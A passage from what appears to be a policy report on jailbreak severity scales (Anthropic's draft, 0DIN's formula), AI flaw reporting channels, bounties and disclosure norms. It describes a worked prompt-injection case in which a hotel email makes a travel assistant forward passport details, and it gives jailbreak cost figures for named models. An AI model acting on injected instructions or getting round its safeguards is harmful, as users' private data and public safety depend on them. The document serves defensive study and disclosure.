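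The ban on lowering a level stops a developer from explaining away an embarrassing total, but the developer can still score the individual axes too low, and those scores involve most of the judgement. A developer that scores the capability gain as zero never reaches the later steps.

Adding the scores also differs from multiplying the earlier chain of probabilities, where one very small number makes the whole risk small. With addition, a well-known, easy and broad jailbreak that gives attackers only slight help can score as high as a narrow, secret one that helps them a great deal. The zero rule prevents this only when a jailbreak gives no help at all, and doesn't address the many that give only a little.

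Severity can also change when the model doesn't. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a researcher keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is public. Anyone deciding whether to publish a jailbreak should therefore grade it as if it were already public.

Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a common piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to illustrate how capability gain changes over time. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could have found it then. The same output from a jailbroken present-day model would provide zero capability gain and be graded CJS-0, because Log4Shell is now famous and attackers could find it with any scanner.

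A CJS level is therefore valid only for a particular date and set of alternative tools, and graders should record both. Graders can't use judgement to lower the result of an assessment, but a new assessment may come out lower because other tools have caught up. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic's tests captured everything Amazon's technique could do, that jailbreak would probably have been CJS-0 in June. An official who disagreed would have had to name something Fable 5 did that the other models could not.

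Anthropic says it will start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. But none of the four axes measures whether anyone is already using a jailbreak, so graders would have to account for that by using their discretion to raise the level.

### The 0DIN score

The bounty programme 0DIN takes a more mechanical approach in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

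$$\text{Score} = 10 \times (0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

Each variable runs from 0 to 1.

- $BV$ is the number of vendors (companies that develop models) whose models the jailbreak affects, divided by the number tested. 0DIN caps this at five.
- $BM$ is the number of individual models affected, divided by the number tested, with a cap of 31.
- $RT$, for retargetability, is the share of the tested subjects on which the jailbreak works. It is zero if nobody can adapt the jailbreak to a different kind of forbidden content.
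- $FD$, for fidelity, is the average quality of the answers out of 100, divided by 100. Quality means detail, correctness and plausibility.

Take an invented jailbreak that works on three of five vendors ($BV = 0.6$), four of ten models ($BM = 0.4$) and two of four subjects ($RT = 0.5$), with answers that average 70 out of 100 ($FD = 0.7$). Its score is

$$10 \times (0.15 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.21) = 5.7$$

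The formula has no term for what attackers could already do. If all the answers repeated a public library book, the jailbreak would still score 5.7, whereas a grader following Anthropic's method would give it zero for capability gain and stop grading.

The formula can also underrate a dangerous finding. Suppose another jailbreak works on only one of the ten models, from one of the five vendors, and only for writing cyberattacks, but the attacks are flawless and no other tool could produce them. Its values are 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 1, so it scores 3.65, well below the jailbreak that gets models to recite a library book. Graders using the CJS scale could give it the highest score for capability gain and then raise its overall level if they thought the total was too low.

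0DIN's standard tests cover illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyrighted text. Retargetability ($RT$) counts every subject equally, so getting a model to recite a novel raises the score as much as getting it to help with a weapon. Software scores the answers mainly by checking for expected details, so the results are quick to reproduce, but they don't show that anyone could carry out the instructions.

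The score also depends on which models the tester includes. If the tester of the first invented jailbreak added five weak models from the same vendors and broke all of them, $BM$ would rise from 4/10 to 9/15 and the score from 5.7 to 6.0, though the jailbreak would be no more dangerous. *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* partly guards against this by requiring a jailbreak to work on at least one model outside three families, including Grok, that 0DIN considers too willing to break content policies.

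The formula's advantage is that two people with the same test results will calculate the same number. It also gives a higher score for spread across companies, which has no separate axis in Anthropic's draft. A coordinator deciding how many companies to warn would find $BV$ more useful than a CJS level, while an official deciding whether to suspend a model would learn more from the capability gain.

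### Other proposals

CNAS suggests four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of them overlap heavily with Anthropic's, but depth is new. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single question, through a longer conversation, or throughout an agent's long task. When the UK institute tested Fable 5, its testers developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend it to longer work by agents. Defenders could use that difference to decide how quickly they need to respond.

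| What graders consider | Anthropic | *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain beyond existing tools | Yes, and zero ends the scoring | No | Yes, under unlocks |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spread across vendors and models | No separate axis | Yes, 40% of the score | No separate axis |
| Effort to use a known technique | Yes | No | No separate axis |
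| How easily attackers can obtain it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate axis | No | Yes |

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's scale, so the proposal seems to build on the same ideas.

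The more important change is in who backs the ideas. Anthropic named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners in its draft. The Forum's members also include OpenAI and Meta, according to its executive director's June testimony to Congress (Meserole, 2026). If all six companies used the same scale, an official could compare how serious a jailbreak of ChatGPT is with how serious a jailbreak of Claude is. Meserole did not list SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, as a member.

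All these schemes are for jailbreaks, and they fit other weaknesses badly. Someone who hijacks an email agent with hidden instructions may gain no new knowledge or skill, but can still steal the victim's messages. Graders of such an attack should consider what the agent can read, what it can do without asking, and whether the victim would notice. The security organisation OWASP is developing a broader scoring system that also covers poisoned training data and misbehaving agents, according to a Resilient Cyber article by a founding member of the project.

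### Developers grading their own models

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers judge reports about their own products, often by unpublished criteria that differ between companies. A developer that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to call a successful jailbreak minor. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, and he says they listen to its findings but dispute their severity. The objection is based on incentives and personal experience, not on a count of reports that developers graded too low.

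The Fable 5 case probably strengthened that incentive, because a developer has much more to lose by admitting to a high grade if it can lead a government to suspend the product. People who report jailbreaks have the opposite incentive, since a higher grade can bring them a larger bounty and more attention. A grade from either side alone therefore deserves some suspicion.

A shared scale helps because outsiders can check the grade against published criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft for that reason. But the companies writing the scale will also be judged by it. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own vulnerability scoring, and would prefer an existing standards group to take over. The industry may be moving away from that option. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies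 plan to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an outside body to grade reports, but they also suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, which wouldn't require a new institution. If the developer overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and count it in published statistics, so a company that routinely overruled experts would be easy to spot.

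Outsiders can also measure a model's safeguards directly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attack, while breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. A dollar figure is harder to dispute than a label such as "medium", but it measures only how hard a model is to break. Someone still has to assess what the attacker gains by breaking it.

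### Moving baselines

In the Log4Shell example, a moving baseline is a strength because it stops people from panicking about abilities that everyone already has. But choosing the baseline is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called it an open question and suggested that companies might need to harmonise their practices.

It is unclear, for instance, whether a competitor's jailbroken model should count as an existing tool. If it does, the least protected model sets the baseline for every company. If Grok 4.5, once jailbroken for $300, could write a certain attack, a jailbreak that got the same attack out of Fable 5 would have almost no capability gain, and Anthropic would have little reason to fix it. That conclusion is reasonable for an attacker who can easily switch models, but it would also weaken every company's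 incentive to improve on the industry's worst safeguards.

A moving baseline can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If three companies release equally capable models in the same month and all three are jailbroken, each jailbreak scores zero because it adds nothing to what attackers can get from the other two models. Yet attackers can now do something that was impossible a month earlier. The score is correct for each company separately, since fixing one model would not help much, but it would badly mislead a government trying to decide whether the industry as a whole has become more dangerous.

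Graders could score capability gain twice, once against the tools available on the day and once against those available at a fixed earlier date, such as a year before. The first score would show how much one company's repair would achieve, and the second how far attackers had advanced overall. Graders could also state whether each alternative tool is a commercial service, which its owner can restrict, or an open-weight model, which will remain available.

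### What a single number leaves out

Two jailbreaks can have the same total score but call for different responses. On an additive scale, one that scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three axes gets 7, and so does one that scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. The first might call for an urgent warning to a few security agencies, and the second for a routine update to a classifier.

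Software security has already had this problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 and partly inspired both Anthropic's scale and 0DIN's. US federal agencies long used its scores to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. The base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a vulnerability or whether they can reach the affected system. The US government has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that accounts for such circumstances.

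The seriousness of a weakness in an AI model likewise depends on how the model is used. A jailbreak of a shop's customer service chatbot may only embarrass the shop, while the same jailbreak of an agent that controls the shop's servers could shut the business down. A model's developer can grade the technique, but each customer has to assess its own exposure. Resilient Cyber predicts that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

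A single number can also hide disagreement between graders. If one expert scores the capability gain as 0 and another as 4, the average of 2 matches neither expert's view. Investigators can use the disagreement to decide what to test next. In June, officials and Anthropic could have identified the tools they were comparing Fable 5 with and run the same tasks on all of them, which is roughly what Anthropic did over the following two weeks.

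A good grading report would therefore give the score on each axis along with the total, the date, the alternative tools tested, the number of attempts, and who did the grading. At least two people should score the finding separately before they discuss it, and the report should include any remaining disagreement. Before governments rely on any of these scales, its designers should give the same set of jailbreak reports to graders from rival companies, government and universities, and publish how often the graders assign the same level.

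## Reporting a weakness to those who can fix it

Most people who find a weakness in an AI model can't fix it themselves, so they have to tell someone who can. Suppose a travel agency lets a researcher test its AI assistant, which reads customers' email. The researcher finds that an instruction hidden in a hotel's message can make the assistant forward a customer's passport details to a stranger. The agency runs the assistant, but another company developed the underlying model, and the same trick may work on other companies' models.

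### Finding the right recipients

The researcher should tell the agency first, because it can act the same day by stopping the assistant from sending email. If the model itself is at fault, the researcher should also tell the model's developer. The researcher may be able to check this by trying the attack on the model outside the agency's product, with the developer's permission. Companies don't always reveal which model their product uses, so Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that companies either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the AI services they depend on.

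If the attack also works on other developers' models, each of those developers needs a report. Recipients seldom pass reports on, so the researcher usually has to send them. Filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

A coordinator can help researchers report a weakness to a company. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between researchers and software companies since 1988, and it accepts reports about any company's AI. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, also coordinates between AI developers and people who report weaknesses. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to had never heard of such coordinators, and some didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had their own reporting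 channels.

### What to put in the report

A report that "Claude gave away private data" is too vague to act on. Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the reporter's location, which can affect which laws apply. Most forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box, so the reporter should volunteer them. The travel agency's researcher might write the following.

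| What to state | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Your chatbot" | The agency's assistant in its Android app, version 4.2, used from the UK; underlying model unknown |
| What happened | "It got hacked" | After reading a hotel's email, it sent an invented passport number to an outside address |
| What should have happened | Nothing stated | It should have ignored instructions in the email and asked the customer before sending anything |
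| Reliability | "It usually works" | It worked in 14 of 50 attempts on November 3, with default settings |
| Possible harm | "Extremely dangerous" | Anyone who can email a customer might obtain that customer's travel documents |
| Who else knows | Nothing stated | Not public; no other company told yet |

The developer also needs the exact inputs, in order, so that its staff can repeat the attack. The report should include any session identifier the product displays, because staff can use it to find the conversation in their logs. Writing "unknown" is better than guessing, because an outsider can rarely tell, for instance, whether a fault comes from the training data or from the product's standing instructions.

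Recipients consider the item in the last row of the table critical for deciding which reports to handle first, since a weakness that is already public is urgent. But of the forms that Longpre and colleagues examined, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this item.

If a model produces sexual images of children, sending them to the developer may itself be a crime. Child safety organisations recommended sending the evidence instead to a body that can lawfully receive it, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, and telling the developer only that the problem exists and which model has it. The receiving body can explain how to submit the evidence.

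Instructions for a weapon may be legal to possess but are dangerous to send by ordinary email. A researcher can describe the attack on the model in general terms, show a redacted extract and ask for a secure way to send the rest.

The report should also propose a timetable for confirming receipt and finishing the repair, and state whom the researcher will contact if nobody replies. (How long to wait before publishing is a separate decision.) Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the 48 companies whose disclosure policies mentioned AI committed to a response time. Only 31% of the other policies did, and some of those promised just to reply as soon as possible.

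### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, which belonged to developers, public databases and coordinators. They consulted the systems' forms between July 2025 and January 2026. The public could not submit anything to the system from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because it was a framework that some governments use internally.

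Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form for security vulnerabilities, CERT/CC, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's page at the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53, on the nonprofit MITRE's form for reporting attacks on AI systems. MITRE required only 15 of its fields, though, fewer than the 18 to 20 required by the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

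The situation is worse for someone with a jailbreak than these counts suggest. Anthropic's form is among the nine that allow public disclosure, but the company's bounty for jailbreaks has much stricter terms. Companies that have a process for coordination also may not use it widely. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

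The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, who disagreed about how long a reporting form should be. Those who report flaws wanted short forms and warned that too many compulsory questions would discourage people from reporting. Those who receive reports wanted more detail, so that they would not have to write back and ask for it.

### FLARE-AI

In response, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a common reporting form meant to satisfy both groups by asking only questions that fit the case. It has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. It starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

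The other two answers determine whether the system treats the report as a hazard, a vulnerability, a real-world incident or a security incident. The travel assistant's fault would be a vulnerability, so the form would include a question about what access an attacker needs. That question would be pointless for a chatbot that gives wrong medical doses by accident.

At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. If the reporter names a particular model, for example, the list includes its developer along with relevant coordinators and databases. The reporter chooses which of them get the report. The software produces a machine-readable file and can convert it into the formats that bodies such as CERT/CC already use. It doesn't keep a copy by default, so a reporter can also download the file and send it privately.

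When the team released FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, much of its delivery system was still a demonstration. People could fill in the form, download a report and see a list of suitable recipients, but the tool delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to accept them, as Zhu and colleagues explain. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the tool as routing reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Until the team confirms that a given recipient is connected, a reporter should check that the report has arrived, because selecting a name on the list may not be enough to deliver it.

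The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for the model. These trials are useful evidence about whether people can complete the form, but developers can still ignore a well-written report.

Sending a report to many organisations also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among 20 recipients would be $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The design reduces this risk by sending developers the full technical details but sending incident databases only what is suitable for the public. A reporter who sends copies manually should do the same.

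### What AI companies agree to accept

Piao and colleagues studied a much larger group of companies, 264 AI vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and the web for each vendor's rules on reporting vulnerabilities, and found rules or at least a contact address for 168 of them. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel. Of all 264 vendors, about 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address.

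Only 48 of the 264 policies, or 18%, mentioned AI weaknesses. The researchers analysed those 48 in detail and used archived copies to track changes from 2018 to August 2025. Two researchers independently classified the same 100 passages and largely agreed, so the results probably don't depend much on who did the classifying. The counts below show how often the policies put each type of weakness in or out of scope.

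| Type of weakness | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of weaknesses that resemble ordinary security problems or threaten their own property. A report of the travel assistant's fault would have a good chance of being accepted, especially if the researcher described it as a leak of customers' data. However, the numbers are small, and the study had no access to the terms of private bounties. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may also still accept a report about it. For example, the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, has fixed a prompt injection although its policy didn't mention AI.

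Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident database draws mostly on news coverage, so it probably contains too many embarrassing chatbot answers and too few unpublicised security failures. Even so, when a chatbot defames someone, the company's best-organised reporting channel will often be for other kinds of problems.

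### Bounties for security bugs and bounties for jailbreaks

The large AI bounties that make headlines are usually for ordinary security bugs. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that OpenAI's bounty originally paid up to $20,000 and excluded problems with the model's behaviour because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The company later raised the maximum to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

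In November 2026 OpenAI again raised its rewards for reporting vulnerabilities in its software (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a basic reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, some of which go to reports with a reliable demonstration. Pogorelec doesn't mention jailbreaks, and nothing in her account of the announcement suggests that finding one could earn the larger sums.

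OpenAI also launched a separate Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for problems that fall outside ordinary security (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that hijack a user's agent, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account bans, but not jailbreaks. The top reward is $7,500, according to Tom Quinn of the technology news site Digit, so a researcher who wants to earn a living has good reason to look for software bugs instead.

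To qualify for the Safety Bug Bounty, a prompt injection must work at least half the time. This rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. The attack on the travel assistant worked in 14 of 50 attempts, or 28%, so it would not qualify even if the assistant were an OpenAI product. A criminal who sent the same email to a thousand customers could still expect to steal about 280 sets of passport details.

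OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns to find jailbreaks that involve particular dangers, such as biological misuse, and researchers must apply to join. Anthropic has a similar bounty for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2026 it also opened a Cyber Jailbreak programme for Fable 5, which pays nothing but has much freer terms.

| Programme | What it accepts | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
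|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private campaigns | Jailbreaks in a chosen field, such as biology | Accepted applicants | Agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks that help with weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Anyone | No agreement; reporters coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic |

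### The complaint about missing channels and secrecy

The terms in this table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who argue that present arrangements leave many researchers with no safe way to report what they find. By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. A researcher who gets a model to help with a chemical weapon, but hasn't been accepted into either bounty programme, must rely on personal contacts or a general email address. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply from SpaceXAI's address.

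They also tried Google's in-product channels. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form for unlawful content. Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works, and Google doesn't promise to act on the form. A thumbs-down may be enough to report one offensive answer, but not a technique that works on hundreds of requests.

CERT/CC and 0DIN both accept reports about AI from the public, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem slightly when they write that there is no safe method outside the bounties. But the gap they describe is real, because a coordinator can't make a developer answer.

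Their second complaint is about confidentiality agreements. In ordinary software security, a researcher traditionally kept quiet publicly for a few months while the company fixed the problem, but could privately tell other affected companies during that time. Anthropic's weapons bounty instead forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Neither agreement clearly lets a researcher warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

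The strictness may also drive away skilled people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't show how many researchers stay away. But Anthropic has warned that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

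Barton-Cooper and Gleave's remaining complaint is that developers grade reports about their own products. This matters more when researchers have signed such an agreement, because if they disagree with a low grade, they can't show the evidence to anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest agreements that keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at any time, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. That seems a reasonable compromise, because attackers most need the exact text that works.

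### Why developers restrict reports

Google mainly argues that a disclosure programme is unsuited to faults in a model's behaviour because they need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Piao and colleagues found similar reasoning in several policies. Google wrote that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Meta excluded some problems because nobody could reproduce them consistently.

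The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the chatbot helps with a cyberattack, which has victims outside the session. The argument that jailbreaks need long-term work is stronger, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 partly supports them, since the company blocked the reported technique in less than three weeks, although the underlying susceptibility to jailbreaks remained, as Google would expect. A developer needs the report for both the quick repair and the long-term research, and can start the repair while the research continues.

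Companies also worry about the number of reports. GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The problem could be worse for jailbreaks, because a small change in wording produces what looks like a new one. Researchers who tested FLARE-AI raised this problem and suggested software that recognises near-duplicates. A developer could also require reports to state how many times a jailbreak was tried and how often it worked, which takes work to produce and is easy to check.

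A more serious reason for secrecy is the danger of an early leak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that attackers could do serious harm with a jailbreak that became public before the developer fixed it. OpenAI's five-stage plan for fixing flaws that AI finds in ordinary software draws on a case involving the programming language PHP. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that, under this plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

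The same caution makes sense for a universal jailbreak, and it justifies strict secrecy until the developer fixes it. It can also justify some secrecy afterwards, because the jailbreak may still work on other companies' models. But if it does, those companies need to know about it, and an agreement that stops the researcher from telling them leaves their users exposed for longer.

Developers may also ignore reports to limit their legal liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help people sue its developer for negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report has less of a record to explain in court. This motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that any developer ignored a report because of it, and outsiders would see the same silence if the safety team were overworked.

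### Proposals for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to take over much of this work. It would check researchers' identities, accept jailbreak reports all year, and grade them against a common standard with help from outside specialists. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would pay the researcher a bounty from a fund financed by the developers, help the researcher publish, and release figures on how long each company took to fix its models.

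CERT/CC is an encouraging precedent, because no software company can suppress a report that CERT/CC also holds. Independent grading of AI flaws has a smaller precedent in the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference. Longpre and colleagues recount that participants submitted reports on an AI model and an independent panel settled disputes about them. That was an organised event whose rules everyone had accepted in advance, so it doesn't show that rival companies would accept a panel's decisions about their main products.

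The clearing house would hold working attacks on many companies' models before the weaknesses were fixed, which would make it an attractive target for criminals and foreign intelligence services. It could limit the damage from a break-in by deleting the full text of each attack once the developers had confirmed receipt, and keeping only a description. But it would need the full text again to check the fix, so either the developers would have to send it back or the researcher would have to store a copy securely.

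The identity checks would exclude people who need to stay anonymous, whereas CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports. The clearing house could accept them too but pay no bounty, since a report can be correct whoever wrote it. Developers would also have to commit their funding several years in advance, because if they could withdraw it after an unwelcome grade, the grading would be little more independent than it is now.

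The US government could run a clearing house itself. CISA already does some of this work by taking reports about any company's systems and coordinating the response with other organisations. CISA has several forms, but the one in Longpre and colleagues' survey is for security incidents, particularly those affecting government and critical infrastructure. It suits a power company that has been attacked much better than a student who has found a jailbreak that nobody has used. It doesn't allow anonymous reports or offer a route to publication.

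Staff at a government clearing house could compare a jailbreak with classified knowledge about weapons, and officials could pressure a developer that ignored a report. But developers might share less with a government that had recently taken a model offline over a disputed jailbreak. Researchers and companies in other countries might also distrust the clearing house, especially if it passed reports to an intelligence agency, which might rather exploit a weakness than see it fixed.

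An independent body required to alert the government to serious cases would probably attract more reports than a government office. It could begin with cyber jailbreaks, because Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak programme already lets researchers tell other affected companies. For weapons jailbreaks, OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to change their confidentiality agreements, which they could do before the new body exists.

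## Deciding what to publish and when

A researcher who has told the right companies about a weakness still has to decide whether to publish it, when, and in how much detail. People who find bugs in ordinary software mostly follow coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the bug, then tell the public after a fix or an agreed delay. AI researchers borrowed this practice in 2019, and it suits some of their findings much better than others.

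### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the debate that followed.

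A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that defenders could study it. The team published the code, at first gave the larger model only to researchers who asked by email, and released it to everyone several months later. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, originally criticised OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this was a reason for more openness, as in information security. Two master's students at Brown University copied GPT-2 and published their copy to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that delays for software vulnerabilities often last only about a month.

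The students showed that two capable people could get round OpenAI's delay, but not that every fraudster could. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, because many others have less talent and computing power. They also object that both sides took their arguments from software security without checking whether the assumptions still held. For example, there is no equivalent of a software patch that would make newspaper readers recognise machine-written articles.

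### Who gains from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework considers separately what attackers and defenders gain from a publication.

Publishing a technique helps attackers little if they would have discovered it themselves or heard of it from each other. It also does little for attackers who don't read research, can't understand it, or lack the money and skill for the rest of an attack. Publication therefore most helps people who can apply a technique but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Within that range, a new insight is most useful to skilled attackers, who can write their own code, while ready-made code is most useful to people who can't.

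Attackers can also learn from defensive research. For example, a paper that explains how a detector works helps defenders build one and helps attackers evade it.

Researchers often argue for publishing on the grounds that another team will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, several teams that would all prefer secrecy could each publish because they expect the others to. The advice is less convincing when a rival paper is certain to appear next week, since withholding then protects almost nobody. The two teams could still agree on a publication date and on what to leave out, though.

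Publishing a weakness helps defenders if it tells them something they wouldn't have found themselves, or draws more people into working on a solution. But a solution must also exist and reach the people at risk, and fields differ most in this respect. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and building owners would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear explosion.

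Publishing software vulnerabilities is unusually favourable to defenders. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, so they learn less from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe consider these good reasons to publish vulnerabilities, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

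Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the reasons for publishing flaws in computer security apply to AI, because many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that society can't easily give up. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

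### Applying the framework to weaknesses in models

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about AI tools that people could misuse, such as text generators. A weakness in a model is more like a software bug, because the developer can try to fix it. The comparison holds better when the developer still controls the copies that people use.

| Question | Ordinary software bug | Jailbreak of a model on the developer's servers | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
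|---|---|---|---|
| How complete is a fix? | Usually complete | Usually partial, since similar jailbreaks may still work | Usually partial, and only in new versions |
| Who has to act? | The vendor, then everyone who runs the software | The developer | Everyone who runs a copy, including attackers |
| How quickly does a fix spread? | Within days for some users, never for others | At once | Never, among people who want the old version |
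| Could attackers find it alone? | Often | Often for simple tricks, seldom for attacks that took experts months | More easily, because they can test a private copy without being banned |

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can protect every user from a reported jailbreak at once, and in that respect jailbreaks are better suited to disclosure than software bugs. But the fix is usually partial, so a published description can help attackers even after the reported technique has stopped working.

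British officials have been more optimistic than Shevlane and Dafoe about applying practices from software security to AI. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute said that bug bounties for AI safeguards could be useful in the same way as vulnerability disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The two positions are compatible, because a bounty gets a finding to the developer whether or not anyone publishes it.

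### What happened after disclosures in software

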